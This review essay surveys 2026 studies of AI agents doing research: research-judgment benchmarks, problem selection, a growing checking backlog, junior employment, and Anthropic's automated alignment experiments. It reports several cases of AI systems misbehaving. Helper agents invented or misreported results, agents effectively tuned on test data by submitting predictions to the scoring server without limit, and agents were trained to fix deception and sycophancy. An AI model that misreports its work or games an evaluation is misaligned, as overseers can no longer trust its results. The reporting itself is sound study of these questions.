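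The table shows how often each model, at medium reasoning effort, picked the corrected plan, as a percentage of cases. Random guessing would score 50%. The human group was 13 doctoral students and postdocs who had never worked on the projects but had an AI assistant to explain the files.

| | With the project's files | With only the two plans |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 59.5 | 63.7 |
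| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 38.9 | 58.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35.1 | 46.8 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 33.1 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 29.2 | 55.8 |
| Researchers new to the project | 73.4 | not tested |

The best score at any effort setting was 63.5 percent, again by Astra. Four of the five models did worse than a coin toss when they could read the files, partly because every case begins with a plan that an AI agent wrote and a person rejected, so a model with similar habits will tend to choose the wrong plan. Sun and colleagues also kept only cases on which the models' answers varied, apart from four that they checked by hand. The scores therefore don't show how often agents go wrong in ordinary research.

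The corrected plans also contain some hindsight. In the programming case, the corrected plan includes the repair to the scoring program, which the senior researcher had not asked for at the time. A careful reader could have found the fault from evidence already in the project's code, but the benchmark still requires somewhat more than the senior researcher knew.

Sun and colleagues' most worrying finding for long projects is that the models' average score fell from 55.8 percent with only the two plans to 39.2 percent when they also read the files. The files included the original agent's mistaken explanations, and in the programming case Opus 5 accepted the false note as fact. The newcomers read the same files and still chose well about three times in four. Asking the models to reconsider helped only a little. The first review corrected 422 wrong answers but changed 302 right ones to wrong,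 and a second review did slightly more harm than good.

Astra is the exception. OpenAI released it eight weeks after Sol, and it scored 24 points higher using the same software to read the files. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but results from mid-2026 models may go out of date quickly. Astra picked the corrected plan in 72 percent of cases about suspicious results but in only 55 percent of cases about whether an experiment addressed the project's question.

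Neither test used a random sample of research decisions. Anthropic started from people's mistakes, which favours the models, while Sun and colleagues started from agents' mistakes, which favours people. Records of everyday work avoid this problem, though they depend on what people remember and are willing to report. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on developing the language model of that name, draws on 769 task records from 56 of the people involved. They described a main difficulty in 588 tasks. In 76 percent of these, a person's help got the work moving again, and in 23 percent the agent recovered by itself. People mostly helped by supplying missing context, or by diagnosing the problem and changing the method. They took over the work in fewer than 1 percent of cases.

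Some of this help can be prepared in advance. In *The End of Consensus Research?*, Burgelin, Guerraoui and colleagues (2026) worked on consensus protocols, the rules that computers holding copies of the same data use to agree on the order of changes. They first gave a general-purpose agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol 20 rounds to find a faster protocol. The agent's results improved in the first two rounds as it applied well-known techniques, but it then spent most of its time on minor engineering. Its best protocol had an average delay 8 percent lower than that of SwiftPaxos, the existing protocol whose code it had received.

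The team then built an organised library of ideas from published protocols, a reusable code structure and tools for checking proofs. With these, an agent found a new protocol in about 24 hours for about $199. Compared with the fastest existing protocol in each case, it cut the average delay by 12 percent when half of the requests changed data and by 33 percent when few did. The comparison with the first agent was not controlled, because that agent's code lacked two protocols that the new protocol builds on. Still, the result suggests that some apparent failures of judgment are gaps in knowledge, and that experts can supply the missing knowledge once and reuse it. Building such a library takes a lot of expert work at first, but probably much less for each later project. Burgelin and colleagues conclude that human experts remain essential before, during and after the search.

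### Evaluation of results

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran "shadow evaluations" in which an agent worked on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tabular data no longer resemble its training data. The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access. The original authors then graded the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

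The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans helped only with logistics and one bug in the agent software. The authors still rejected both papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on changed data 1 out of 6.

Both authors said that the agents' opening hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, so the agents went wrong after that stage. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other agent tried six approaches and dropped them all within 14 hours on the basis of small tests, though it had 110 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the kind it had sought could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original authors, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents finished with more than half of their model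 budget unspent.

The agents could also ask for reviews from a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper and the conference's review form. Its last reviews included many of the same objections that the authors raised.

| Paper | Author's criticism | Agent's own final review |
|---|---|---|
| Personas | The traits studied looked hand-picked | The traits were hand-picked and made the easiest possible case |
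| Personas | A key measure was weak and possibly circular | A fixed list of words might measure topic instead of wordiness |
| Personas | Heavy hedging hid what the agent had done | A 40-line hedged passage argued with imaginary reviewers |
| Changed data | A few failed signals cannot show that none exists | Six hand-designed statistics cannot show that there is no advantage |
| Changed data | The paper added little to earlier work | The results largely confirmed what people already believed |

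The authors gave these objections more weight, treating the choice of data as a fatal flaw, while the self-reviews listed it among many minor complaints and mostly ended in a "weak reject". The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither agent abandoned its approach and started again, although no self-review recommended acceptance. The agents could recognise a flaw but did not act on what it implied for the project, so part of the failure was in how they chose next steps.

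These reviews may be less discerning than they look. Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers deserved rejection, so nobody can tell whether the reviewer recognised bad work or would have rejected anything. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) both cite a benchmark on which language models make the opposite error and readily approve unsound research proposals. Showing that agents can evaluate results would require giving them a mixture of good and bad papers and checking whether their rankings match those of experts.

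Agents did better at well-specified factual checks, such as comparing a reported number with a log, than at fuzzier judgments, such as whether a paper deserves publication. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which helper agents invented or misreported results, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. The researchers also found no evidence that the agents hid or misrepresented experiments to make a paper look stronger.

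The study covers only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI system had written them. The graders had also spent months on their own answers and might have preferred them. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The instructions also required a paper, so an agent could not report that it had found nothing worth publishing. But the scores were so low that these biases probably did not change the verdicts. When the team repeated the changed-data project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, most of the same failures appeared, although this agent found a real dataset to work with. Both companies have since released stronger models.

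### Problem selection

In these studies, the researchers usually chose the problem. Kirgis and colleagues gave the agents a question. *Into the Unknown* (2026) gives an agent a direction from an existing paper's author and tests whether the agent can carry it out. In Anthropic's project on automated alignment researchers, the agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. Success in any of these settings would show little about how well agents choose problems.

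Zhong and colleagues tested how well agents choose problems by comparing their choices with those of whole research communities. They gave agents the literature of four areas of computer science up to the end of 2025 and had them propose new research. They compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers published in the same areas between January and August 2026. As a human baseline, they measured how closely the 2026 papers matched one another. The agents reached about 26 percent of that baseline on the literature they cited and 18 percent on ideas.

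Zhong and colleagues conclude that agents find the directions that people work on but struggle to turn them into concrete approaches. The agents matched people's problems far more often than their methods. But they also seem weak at choosing problems, since they covered a wide range only when the researchers assigned them topics. In a comparison of equal numbers of human papers and agent proposals on automated research, the papers covered 200 distinct tasks. One model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, covered 192 when it received a topic and could read other agents' proposals, but only 36 when it chose freely.

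Agreement with later papers is an imperfect measure of research taste. Researchers follow fashion and funding, and a good idea that nobody pursued would count as a miss. The human authors could also read papers that appeared during 2026, which the agents could not. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models tested, matched the most human ideas but got the lowest ratings from expert reviewers, so a high match does not guarantee a good proposal.

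Eleven expert reviewers rated 96 AI proposals and 96 human papers without being told who had written them. The proposals averaged 50 out of 100 for expected success and the human papers averaged 71, but the gap on presentation was only 4 points. Proposals with no human counterpart had the lowest expected success, which suggests that few of them were good ideas that people had missed. However, reviewers guessed that AI had written 86 percent of the proposals and 39 percent of the human papers, so the blinding did not work well. The test also used mostly small or mid-size models, so it may understate what the strongest models can do.

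Kanke tested stronger models on a narrower choice, which experiments to run after reading a paper. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, each read seven new papers on language processing. For each paper, a model proposed five cheap experiments and ranked them by how worthwhile they were, once as a single agent and once as a team. Another agent then ran all the experiments, and three AI auditors judged the results.

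The audits and a literature search found 194 of the 415 experiments to be sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those went beyond the original paper in a way reviewing models considered non-obvious. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced two-thirds of all the experiments that did this. Only about 5 percent of the experiments opened a new direction, while most extended the paper, often in a way many researchers would have tried next.

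The agents were worse at choosing among their own ideas. An agent's first choice was the experiment the auditors valued most in 38 percent of cases, against 20 percent for a random pick. But the experiment the agent had written down first did about as well (a difference of 3 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from −8 to 15). The agents tended to write down their most obvious ideas first and then rank them in roughly that order. Before the experiments ran, the agents estimated the chance that each result would pass a threshold they had set. These forecasts beat a simple base rate but were not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had read only the paper and the five plans. Kanke did not compare the agents with human researchers, and AI models supplied all the labels, so agents may not be worse than people at this.

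### What the companies report

The AI companies' own figures mostly show how much work they hand over to AI. In September 2026, Anthropic reported on its R&D Automation Index that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic notes that its own models did the rating. A constant bias in Claude's favor would inflate both numbers, so it would not easily explain the rise, though a change in the rating model or the mix of work could have contributed. The larger limitation is that Claude can lead a piece of work without having decided that it was worth doing, and the index does not show whether the problems Claude worked on were as good as the ones senior researchers would have picked.

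OpenAI's claim in the same month to have built an automated research intern is narrower. The company defines the intern as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to *Atria Dawn*, OpenAI reported that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. People at the company still set the research priorities, so the claim is about agents carrying out research and choosing some next steps. It isn't evidence for or against their ability to choose problems.

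The Atria Dawn records separate who proposed an option from who chose it. In decisions about methods and parameters, the most common pattern, at 55.4 percent, was for an agent to propose an option and a person to select it. Agents supplied the proposal in only 16.9 percent of decisions about goals or scope, and people made the final choice in 93.4 percent. Most of the agents' proposals were variations within a direction that a researcher had already fixed. Respondents may have been reluctant to say that an AI system had made the decision, so the real share of human choices could be lower. Making the final choice also doesn't prove that people choose better, since a busy researcher can approve whatever an agent suggests.

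Other companies worked in a similar way, at least early in the year. Kanke cites a METR report covering February and March 2026, which found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. Most of the rise in Anthropic's index came after that period.

### The trend and a test of problem selection

The evidence best supports forecasting that agents will make a growing share of the next-step choices in computational research. Mythos Preview did better than the older Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's test. In Sun and colleagues' test, the newest model, Astra, did much better than the other four, though those four did not improve steadily with release date. In the earlier example of a project that needs 0.2 units of human judgment, the hours people spend deciding what to try next would probably shrink first. How well agents will judge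 results is harder to forecast, because their reviews have found real flaws but nobody has shown that agents can tell good work from bad.

Problem selection has no comparable trend. In Zhong and colleagues' test, the two models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the four newer ones. Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed more original experiments than the other models in Kanke's test, but those were small follow-ups to a paper Kanke had chosen. Extending the next-step results to problem selection assumes that the same training improves both. That may be true, but feedback on the choice of problems comes far more slowly than feedback on next steps.

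A convincing test would give agents and senior researchers the same literature and budget, and ask each to commit to a list of problems. An independent team would then work on every problem, so that differences in execution did not affect the comparison. Kanke proposes something close to this for small experiments, with agents and people each allocating a fixed budget. Someone would have to rewrite all the proposals in one style, since reviewers could usually recognise AI-written ones. A year or more later, judges who did not know who had chosen each problem would rate the results. They would compare the best results on each list as well as the averages, because a few important findings can justify many failures. If the agents' lists did as well as the senior researchers' in several fields, that would be strong evidence that agents can select problems.

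The test would also have to be large. If about a fifth of the problems on each list turned out to be worthwhile, testing 100 per side would measure the difference between agents and people only to within about 11 percentage points. Narrowing that to 5 points would take about 500 per side. Kanke's small experiments cost about $3 each in model use and computing when a single agent proposed them and about $5 when a team did, so a test of that size is affordable for minor follow-ups. If each problem took a research group a year, the test would take 1,000 group-years.

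## What happens to human research work when execution becomes cheap

Cheap execution might lead laboratories to employ more people or fewer. The precedents don't settle which, partly because nobody counted the workers properly. Better data is available on agents, because companies can log who used which tool and when, and economists can compare payrolls with lists of the tasks that AI can do. Most of the measurements so far come from software, which is the closest case to research that has data. But users often find out quickly whether a program works, whereas a wrong research finding can survive for years.

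### Checking as the new limit

In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026), two researchers at Purdue University, obtained more research from groups of AI agents than they could read. They gave the agents a scope, ranging from one narrow topic to a whole field, along with literature, software and an instruction to make correct and useful progress without stopping. They supplied no scientific ideas, and the agents chose which problems to work on. The subscriptions cost $800 a month. Within weeks the agents had produced material for 45 papers in optimization theory and physical science, 22 of them complete drafts, and eight proposals for laboratory experiments in catalysis.

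Gusev and Bernal Neira then estimated that a full review would take one person about 160 working days, or more than seven months, at three working days for each of the 53 items. They assumed the three-day figure and think it is probably too low for a careful check. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they don't know how much of the rest is correct or new.

In an ordinary project, producing a result takes months, and by the end the author understands it well enough to vouch for it. Here the authors had vouched for almost none of the results. The backlog fits the weak-link argument, since execution now takes little effort and the remaining human step, vouching for results, limits what anyone can use. It fits less well with the idea that people keep all the work that requires judgment, because the agents had also done most of the problem selection.

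Gusev and Bernal Neira also cite a survey of 637 American and British scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. Among those who said that AI saved them time, 46 percent used over a quarter of that time to check its output. For many scientists, checking therefore reduces the gain without cancelling it. Someone who saves eight hours a week and spends three of them checking still gains five hours. The figure leaves out scientists who save no time, some of whom may spend all the time AI would have saved them on checking.

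People under pressure may also skip the checking. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) describes three teams whose AI assistants produced material faster than the teams could evaluate it. Two of the teams independently wrote that they had "plowed ahead instead of vetting". Three teams is a small sample, and the paper presents its explanation as a hypothesis for others to test. But it points to a gap in the optimists' reasoning, because a shortage of checking raises demand for checkers only if someone insists that the checking be done.

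Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed three large preprint repositories and found that scientists who use language models produce manuscripts faster. They also found that complex language, once a rough sign of quality, is becoming an unreliable one. Journal reviewers therefore have more papers to read and can rely less on the writing to sort them.

### How one company handled the backlog

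Anthropic reported that human code review had become a bottleneck but gave no figures for the backlog. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures one at a mid-sized software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked the engineers to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each of them completed. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reads before it is added. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

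By the end, the company was handling 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, with only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It closed most of the gap with automated code review.

| Share of pull requests that received | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| A human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
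| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These shares show less human checking per change, but the total amount of checking increased. If the figures cover roughly the same months as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that a person looked at rose about 2.4-fold, and the number that received a written comment rose by about two-thirds. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, so most of the additional careful reading probably came from additional reviewers.

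Optimists can point to the growth in total human checking. The case for a break with precedent rests on how quickly the substitution happened, since automated review overtook human review within months of the target. Quality did not visibly suffer. The company reversed about the same share of changes as before, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures miss slow damage, such as code that nobody understands any more. He and colleagues also regard the company as an unusually favourable case, because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

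AI developers' public code is weaker evidence of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code repositories from 224 organisations. By the end of the period, at least 17 percent of pull requests showed traces of AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests without such traces, and the rate for those with traces was typically about 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the paper weights by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people account for it. Among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell below 30 percent, from an already low 50 percent or so in early 2024, before such tools were in use.

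### Whether checking will stay a human job

Gusev and Bernal Neira distinguish three levels of checking. A machine can check a formal proof or rerun a calculation, an agent can judge an argument, and a person can do the same. They expect work to move from people to machines, and their own project is an example. Agents wrote a program to certify lower bounds for optimization problems and first reported success on 269 of 289 test problems. Other agents later audited the program and found that it had accepted invalid steps. The agents repaired it, withdrew the claim and eventually certified 203. Every error Gusev and Bernal Neira know of in the collection came to light this way, before a person had looked. But they did no independent human review for comparison, and errors the agents missed may remain.

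Agents that check one another's work tend to miss the same things. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a finding that a panel of nine AI judges can be worth only about two independent votes. Suppose each judge misses a given error 30 percent of the time. Nine independent judges would all miss it about twice in 100,000 cases, while two would both miss it 9 percent of the time. Human reviewers are useful because they make different mistakes from the machines, even if they make more of them. People can also be held responsible for an approval. This protects a role for some people, though perhaps not a large one.

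Checking might take few people because experts can read a sample. Suppose a field wants to be 95 percent confident that serious errors affect no more than 5 percent of the papers its agent reviewers accept. A random sample of 59 papers is enough if experts find no serious errors in it, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At three days each, those papers would take 177 working days, and the total would be about the same for a million accepted papers as for a thousand. Sampling would not have helped Gusev and Bernal Neira with their 53 items, but it would help a field flooded with papers by agents. Experts would have to repeat the exercise for each new model and each kind of result, and they would have to read more if they found errors. The need for checkers would still grow with the number of fields and models, and hardly at all with the number of papers, so the elastic demand for research that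 optimists rely on would create little extra work for checkers.

In laboratory science, the experiments themselves often limit progress. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Stanford researcher Gary Peltz looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He picked two candidates, and the company's research agent, Co-Scientist, picked three. Two of the agent's picks worked in tests on live human liver cells, and neither of Peltz's did. Google DeepMind chose this success story to illustrate its own product, but even here neither Peltz nor the agent could tell which drugs would work until someone ran the tests.

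A slow step in research does not necessarily employ many people, although optimists sometimes treat this kind of bottleneck as good news for researchers. Cells take as long to grow whether a robot or a technician tends them. If agents generate more hypotheses than laboratories can test, the scarce resources may be equipment and time, and funders might reasonably buy more machines before they hire more scientists. Google DeepMind recommends opening up existing facilities and investing in automated laboratories, though it notes that automated laboratories suit only some fields and are still at an early stage.

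Checking is therefore likely to move to machines soonest in mathematics and code, where a computer can do much of it easily. People should keep doing it longer where they have to judge whether a result matters, or whether a formal proof proves what the paper claims. Anthropic expects that even if AI systems came to build their own successors, people would shift most of their effort to oversight and verification. Gusev and Bernal Neira doubt that people would want such work or do it well. They point out that a signature looks the same whether or not the signer has read the paper. The reviewers in He and colleagues' study approved about twice as many changes without comment as before, as one would expect if Gusev and Bernal Neira are right.

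### More activity, less output

Measures of activity have risen far more than measures of finished work. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on who used AI tools. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, to avoid comparing adopters with people whose AI use was unrecorded. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from software that completes a line of code to agents that work alone.

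| Measure | Level after adopting AI tools (1 = no change) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose 180 percent, but releases rose only 30 percent. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human bottlenecks such as reviewing code and managing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows, slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. In the earlier example, where execution makes up 80 percent of a project's cost, if people spent the same hours on judgment, infinitely good execution would raise output by only about 71 percent at an elasticity of 0.25, compared with a doubling at 0.3.

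This is the best direct evidence for weak links, and it covers agents as well as simpler tools. But the estimate depends on treating releases as the final output. A team that releases a new version every month may keep doing so after AI doubles the number of improvements in each one. The data would then appear to show a bottleneck, even though the team was only keeping to its schedule. Demirer and colleagues also warn that their figures may not carry over to other fields.

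The bottleneck that slows growth in output also limits how many jobs AI can remove, as long as humans still do the work at that step. If each developer releases 30 percent more, a company that wants the same number of releases still needs about 77 percent of its developers. If releases had risen as much as commits, it would need about 36 percent.

Employment would then depend on how much more software people want. In four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps, but no increase in how much people used them in the first three months after launch. A growing share of new apps failed to reach a modest audience. The new apps may be poor, or users may need more time to find them. Either way, the result is evidence against O'Reilly's assumption of a twentyfold increase in useful software, at least for consumer apps. Demirer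 and colleagues had no data on software that companies write for their own use, which may account for much of the unmet demand.

He and colleagues did find more output inside a company. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Other things changed at the company too, and their main estimate is that AI accounted for a 1.46-fold increase. The gain was about 12 percent when a developer first used the tools and grew with months of use. Developers did not seem to be splitting their work to meet the target, because the median pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. They did not measure the value of the additional code.

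Total pull requests rose 3.1-fold while each active developer produced about 2.1 times as many, so about one and a half times as many people must have been contributing code. The study does not report hiring, and some of the new contributors may have been existing staff. Managers increased their output more than any other group. In this respect the company resembles General Motors after FORTRAN, when engineers began writing their own programs. The increase in contributors is only mild evidence for the old pattern, because the firm was probably growing anyway.

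Anthropic's numbers show a similar gap between activity and output. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much as they would without it, and Anthropic believes the true figure was somewhat lower. The company also describes work that would not have happened without AI. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of errors, a job the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. There is clearly demand for such work when it costs little, but here Claude supplied nearly all the additional labor.

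### Young workers in exposed jobs

Payroll data are the closest available evidence on employment itself. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use records up to June 2026 from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They find no sign of widespread job losses from AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment after November 2022 fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the least exposed. Employment in the most exposed group is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the least exposed (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81). The gap was 15 percent a year earlier.

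Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Companies mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing those they already employed. The declines were in occupations where people mainly use AI to do a task for them. Employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers, in occupations where people mainly use AI to help with a task. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what a new graduate has, and complements what people learn from experience.

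If that explanation is right, the old pattern still holds for people who already have judgment but fails for people who would have acquired it on the job. Research might be especially vulnerable to this split because junior researchers have traditionally earned their place by running experiments and cleaning data, and have learned to choose problems while doing so.

The explanation is disputed. Fortune (2026) reports that critics objected as soon as the first version of the study appeared in August 2025. Other changes affected the same occupations at about the same time. Interest rates rose, which hurts companies that borrow to grow, and technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic. Remote work may have made it easier to send junior tasks abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that the gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and when they account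 for interest rates and remote work. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

The gap between exposed and unexposed occupations shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for how much education an occupation requires. This could mean that education is the real cause, or that AI affects occupations through their education requirements. The two groups had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the decline.

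According to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young, exposed workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. The British findings make it less likely that the effect is peculiar to ADP's clients. But ChatGPT appeared at the end of November 2022, so any decline that began earlier that year must have had another cause. AI probably explains some of the gap by now, because the decline follows how people use AI in each occupation, which no rival explanation predicts, but nobody knows how much.

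### Research jobs

The headline payroll figures group occupations by their exposure to AI, so they do not show researchers separately. Research posts may also respond later than other jobs. Universities admit doctoral students on funding agreed years earlier, and a grant often specifies how many people it will pay for, so a laboratory that needs fewer assistants today might not reduce its headcount until the grant ends. Useful data would cover the same laboratories over several years, with separate counts of technicians, doctoral students and senior scientists, and each laboratory's spending on AI.

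Institutions already have a financial incentive to use agents instead of hiring researchers. Gusev and Bernal Neira spent $800 a month on agents that produced more candidate papers than they think a typical researcher in their fields publishes in years, and they ask why an institution would pay a person instead of buying computing time. The comparison favors the agents, because nobody has finished checking the papers and usage at normal commercial prices would have cost more than $15,000 in the first four weeks. Google DeepMind expects junior scientists to worry that their institutions will spend money on AI instead of staff.

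Some researchers' accounts of how their work is changing fit both sides of the argument. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (2026) collects comments from mathematicians near the start of their careers. One reports spending less time on the details of arguments and more on the big picture and on formulating problems, as the old pattern predicts. The same mathematician expects that AI "might soon overtake me even in those tasks" within about a year. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026), in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, argue that replacement has already begun, as researchers turn from creating work to curating what AI produces. If they are right, the number of researchers could stay the same for some time while they understand less and less of the work they sign.

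## What agents can and cannot do in AI safety research

AI safety is one of the few fields where researchers have given agents an open problem and compared their results with people's. Anthropic ran two such experiments in 2026 with agents built on its Claude models, and the agents outscored the people in both. The company has released the code for both, so outsiders can check the results.

### Teaching a strong model with a weak one

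If AI systems become more capable than their human supervisors, the supervisors will sometimes give wrong feedback without knowing it. Researchers can't study that situation directly yet, so they imitate it with two language models, a setup called weak-to-strong supervision. A small model stands in for the human supervisor and labels training examples, with many mistakes, and a larger model learns from the labels. Researchers hope the larger model will use what it already knows to outperform the small model.

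Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the full report on the April experiment, scored each method by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

W is the weak teacher's score on a test, S is the strong model's score after learning from the teacher, and C is the strong model's score after learning from correct labels. If the teacher scores 60 percent, and the strong model scores 65 percent after learning from the teacher and 80 percent after learning from correct labels, the PGR is 5/20, or 0.25. A PGR of 1 means the teacher's mistakes did not lower the strong model's score.

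In the main task, the models had to tell which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers, reaching a best PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel for five days. Each proposed ideas, trained models, analysed the results, and shared findings and code with the others on a forum. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. The work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

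The comparison is biased in favor of the agents. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, about a seventh of the agents' total, and these two were tuning existing methods. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents were in effect tuning their methods on the test data, because they could send predictions to a scoring server without limit.

Results on tasks the agents had not worked on are better evidence. Wen and colleagues applied the agents' best method to judging mathematical answers and computer code, adjusting its settings but not its design. It reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the human baseline. Another of the agents' methods reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse.

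The researchers then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's own training system. The model improved by half a point, which is within the noise. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary, calls this the agents' most effective method, but the full report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The method estimates how often the weak teacher is wrong about different kinds of example, combines that with the strong model's own predictions to correct the labels, and trains the strong model on the corrected labels. On the commercial data, the strong model's predictions were too weak to correct much. Wen and colleagues suspect that their way of eliciting those predictions was too crude, and one failed transfer doesn't show that the other methods would fail. But they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular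 models and data the agents started with.

People chose the problem, built the datasets and decided how to score the results. They also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as reweighting the training data. A second team of nine agents without starting points soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under 0.7, compared with 0.97 for the first team. Nine short hints from people therefore appear to account for most of the difference, though the comparison includes only one team of each kind.

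### Fixing ten alignment failures

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to fix ten known faults of language models, one at a time, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The faults included sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief; deception, in which a model under pressure states something it has shown it knows to be false; and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the literature and the other agents' results, wrote a short paper describing a new training method, and used it to train a small model for about half an hour.

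Three to five benchmarks measured each fault. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed:

share closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The overall score was the geometric mean of these shares, so a method had to improve results on every benchmark to score above zero. An automatic check also disqualified methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

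The agents' best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing kept their advantage on models up to 4.7 times larger and in nearly all simulated conversations in which another AI model tried to provoke the bad behavior. These checks are stronger than the ones in April.

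The check on general abilities ruled out a collapse but could miss a substantial loss. In an appendix to the company blog version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner report that the models became worse at following instructions in all ten cases. For five of the faults, the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points. The sample was so small that a method could pass unless the drop exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points.

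For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours. Chen and colleagues carried out every idea as written, but the researchers could not see the results and revise. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after 6.4 hours on average.

The agents had roughly 150 attempts at each fault, while each human idea had one. That matters a great deal because a single unimproved benchmark brings the score to zero. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the abilities check and scored above zero. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 percent. The first figure averages the best results of several agent runs, while the second averages six human proposals, good and bad. The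 agents' best method was only about 20 percent better than the best of the six proposals. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison.

The two best ideas for reducing deception, one from an agent and one from a human, were also similar. Both used the model's own honest answers to train it to answer under pressure as it would without pressure. The agent's version added pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they contained a true or a false statement, so that the model would learn to correct only false ones. The human's version gave its training settings as "starting values to tune", but nobody tuned them. The agents' main advantage over this researcher was that they could try again.

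Chen and colleagues put an agent's model use at about $4 an hour, far less than the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, excluding computing time for training, while one researcher's eight-hour day cost $1,200.

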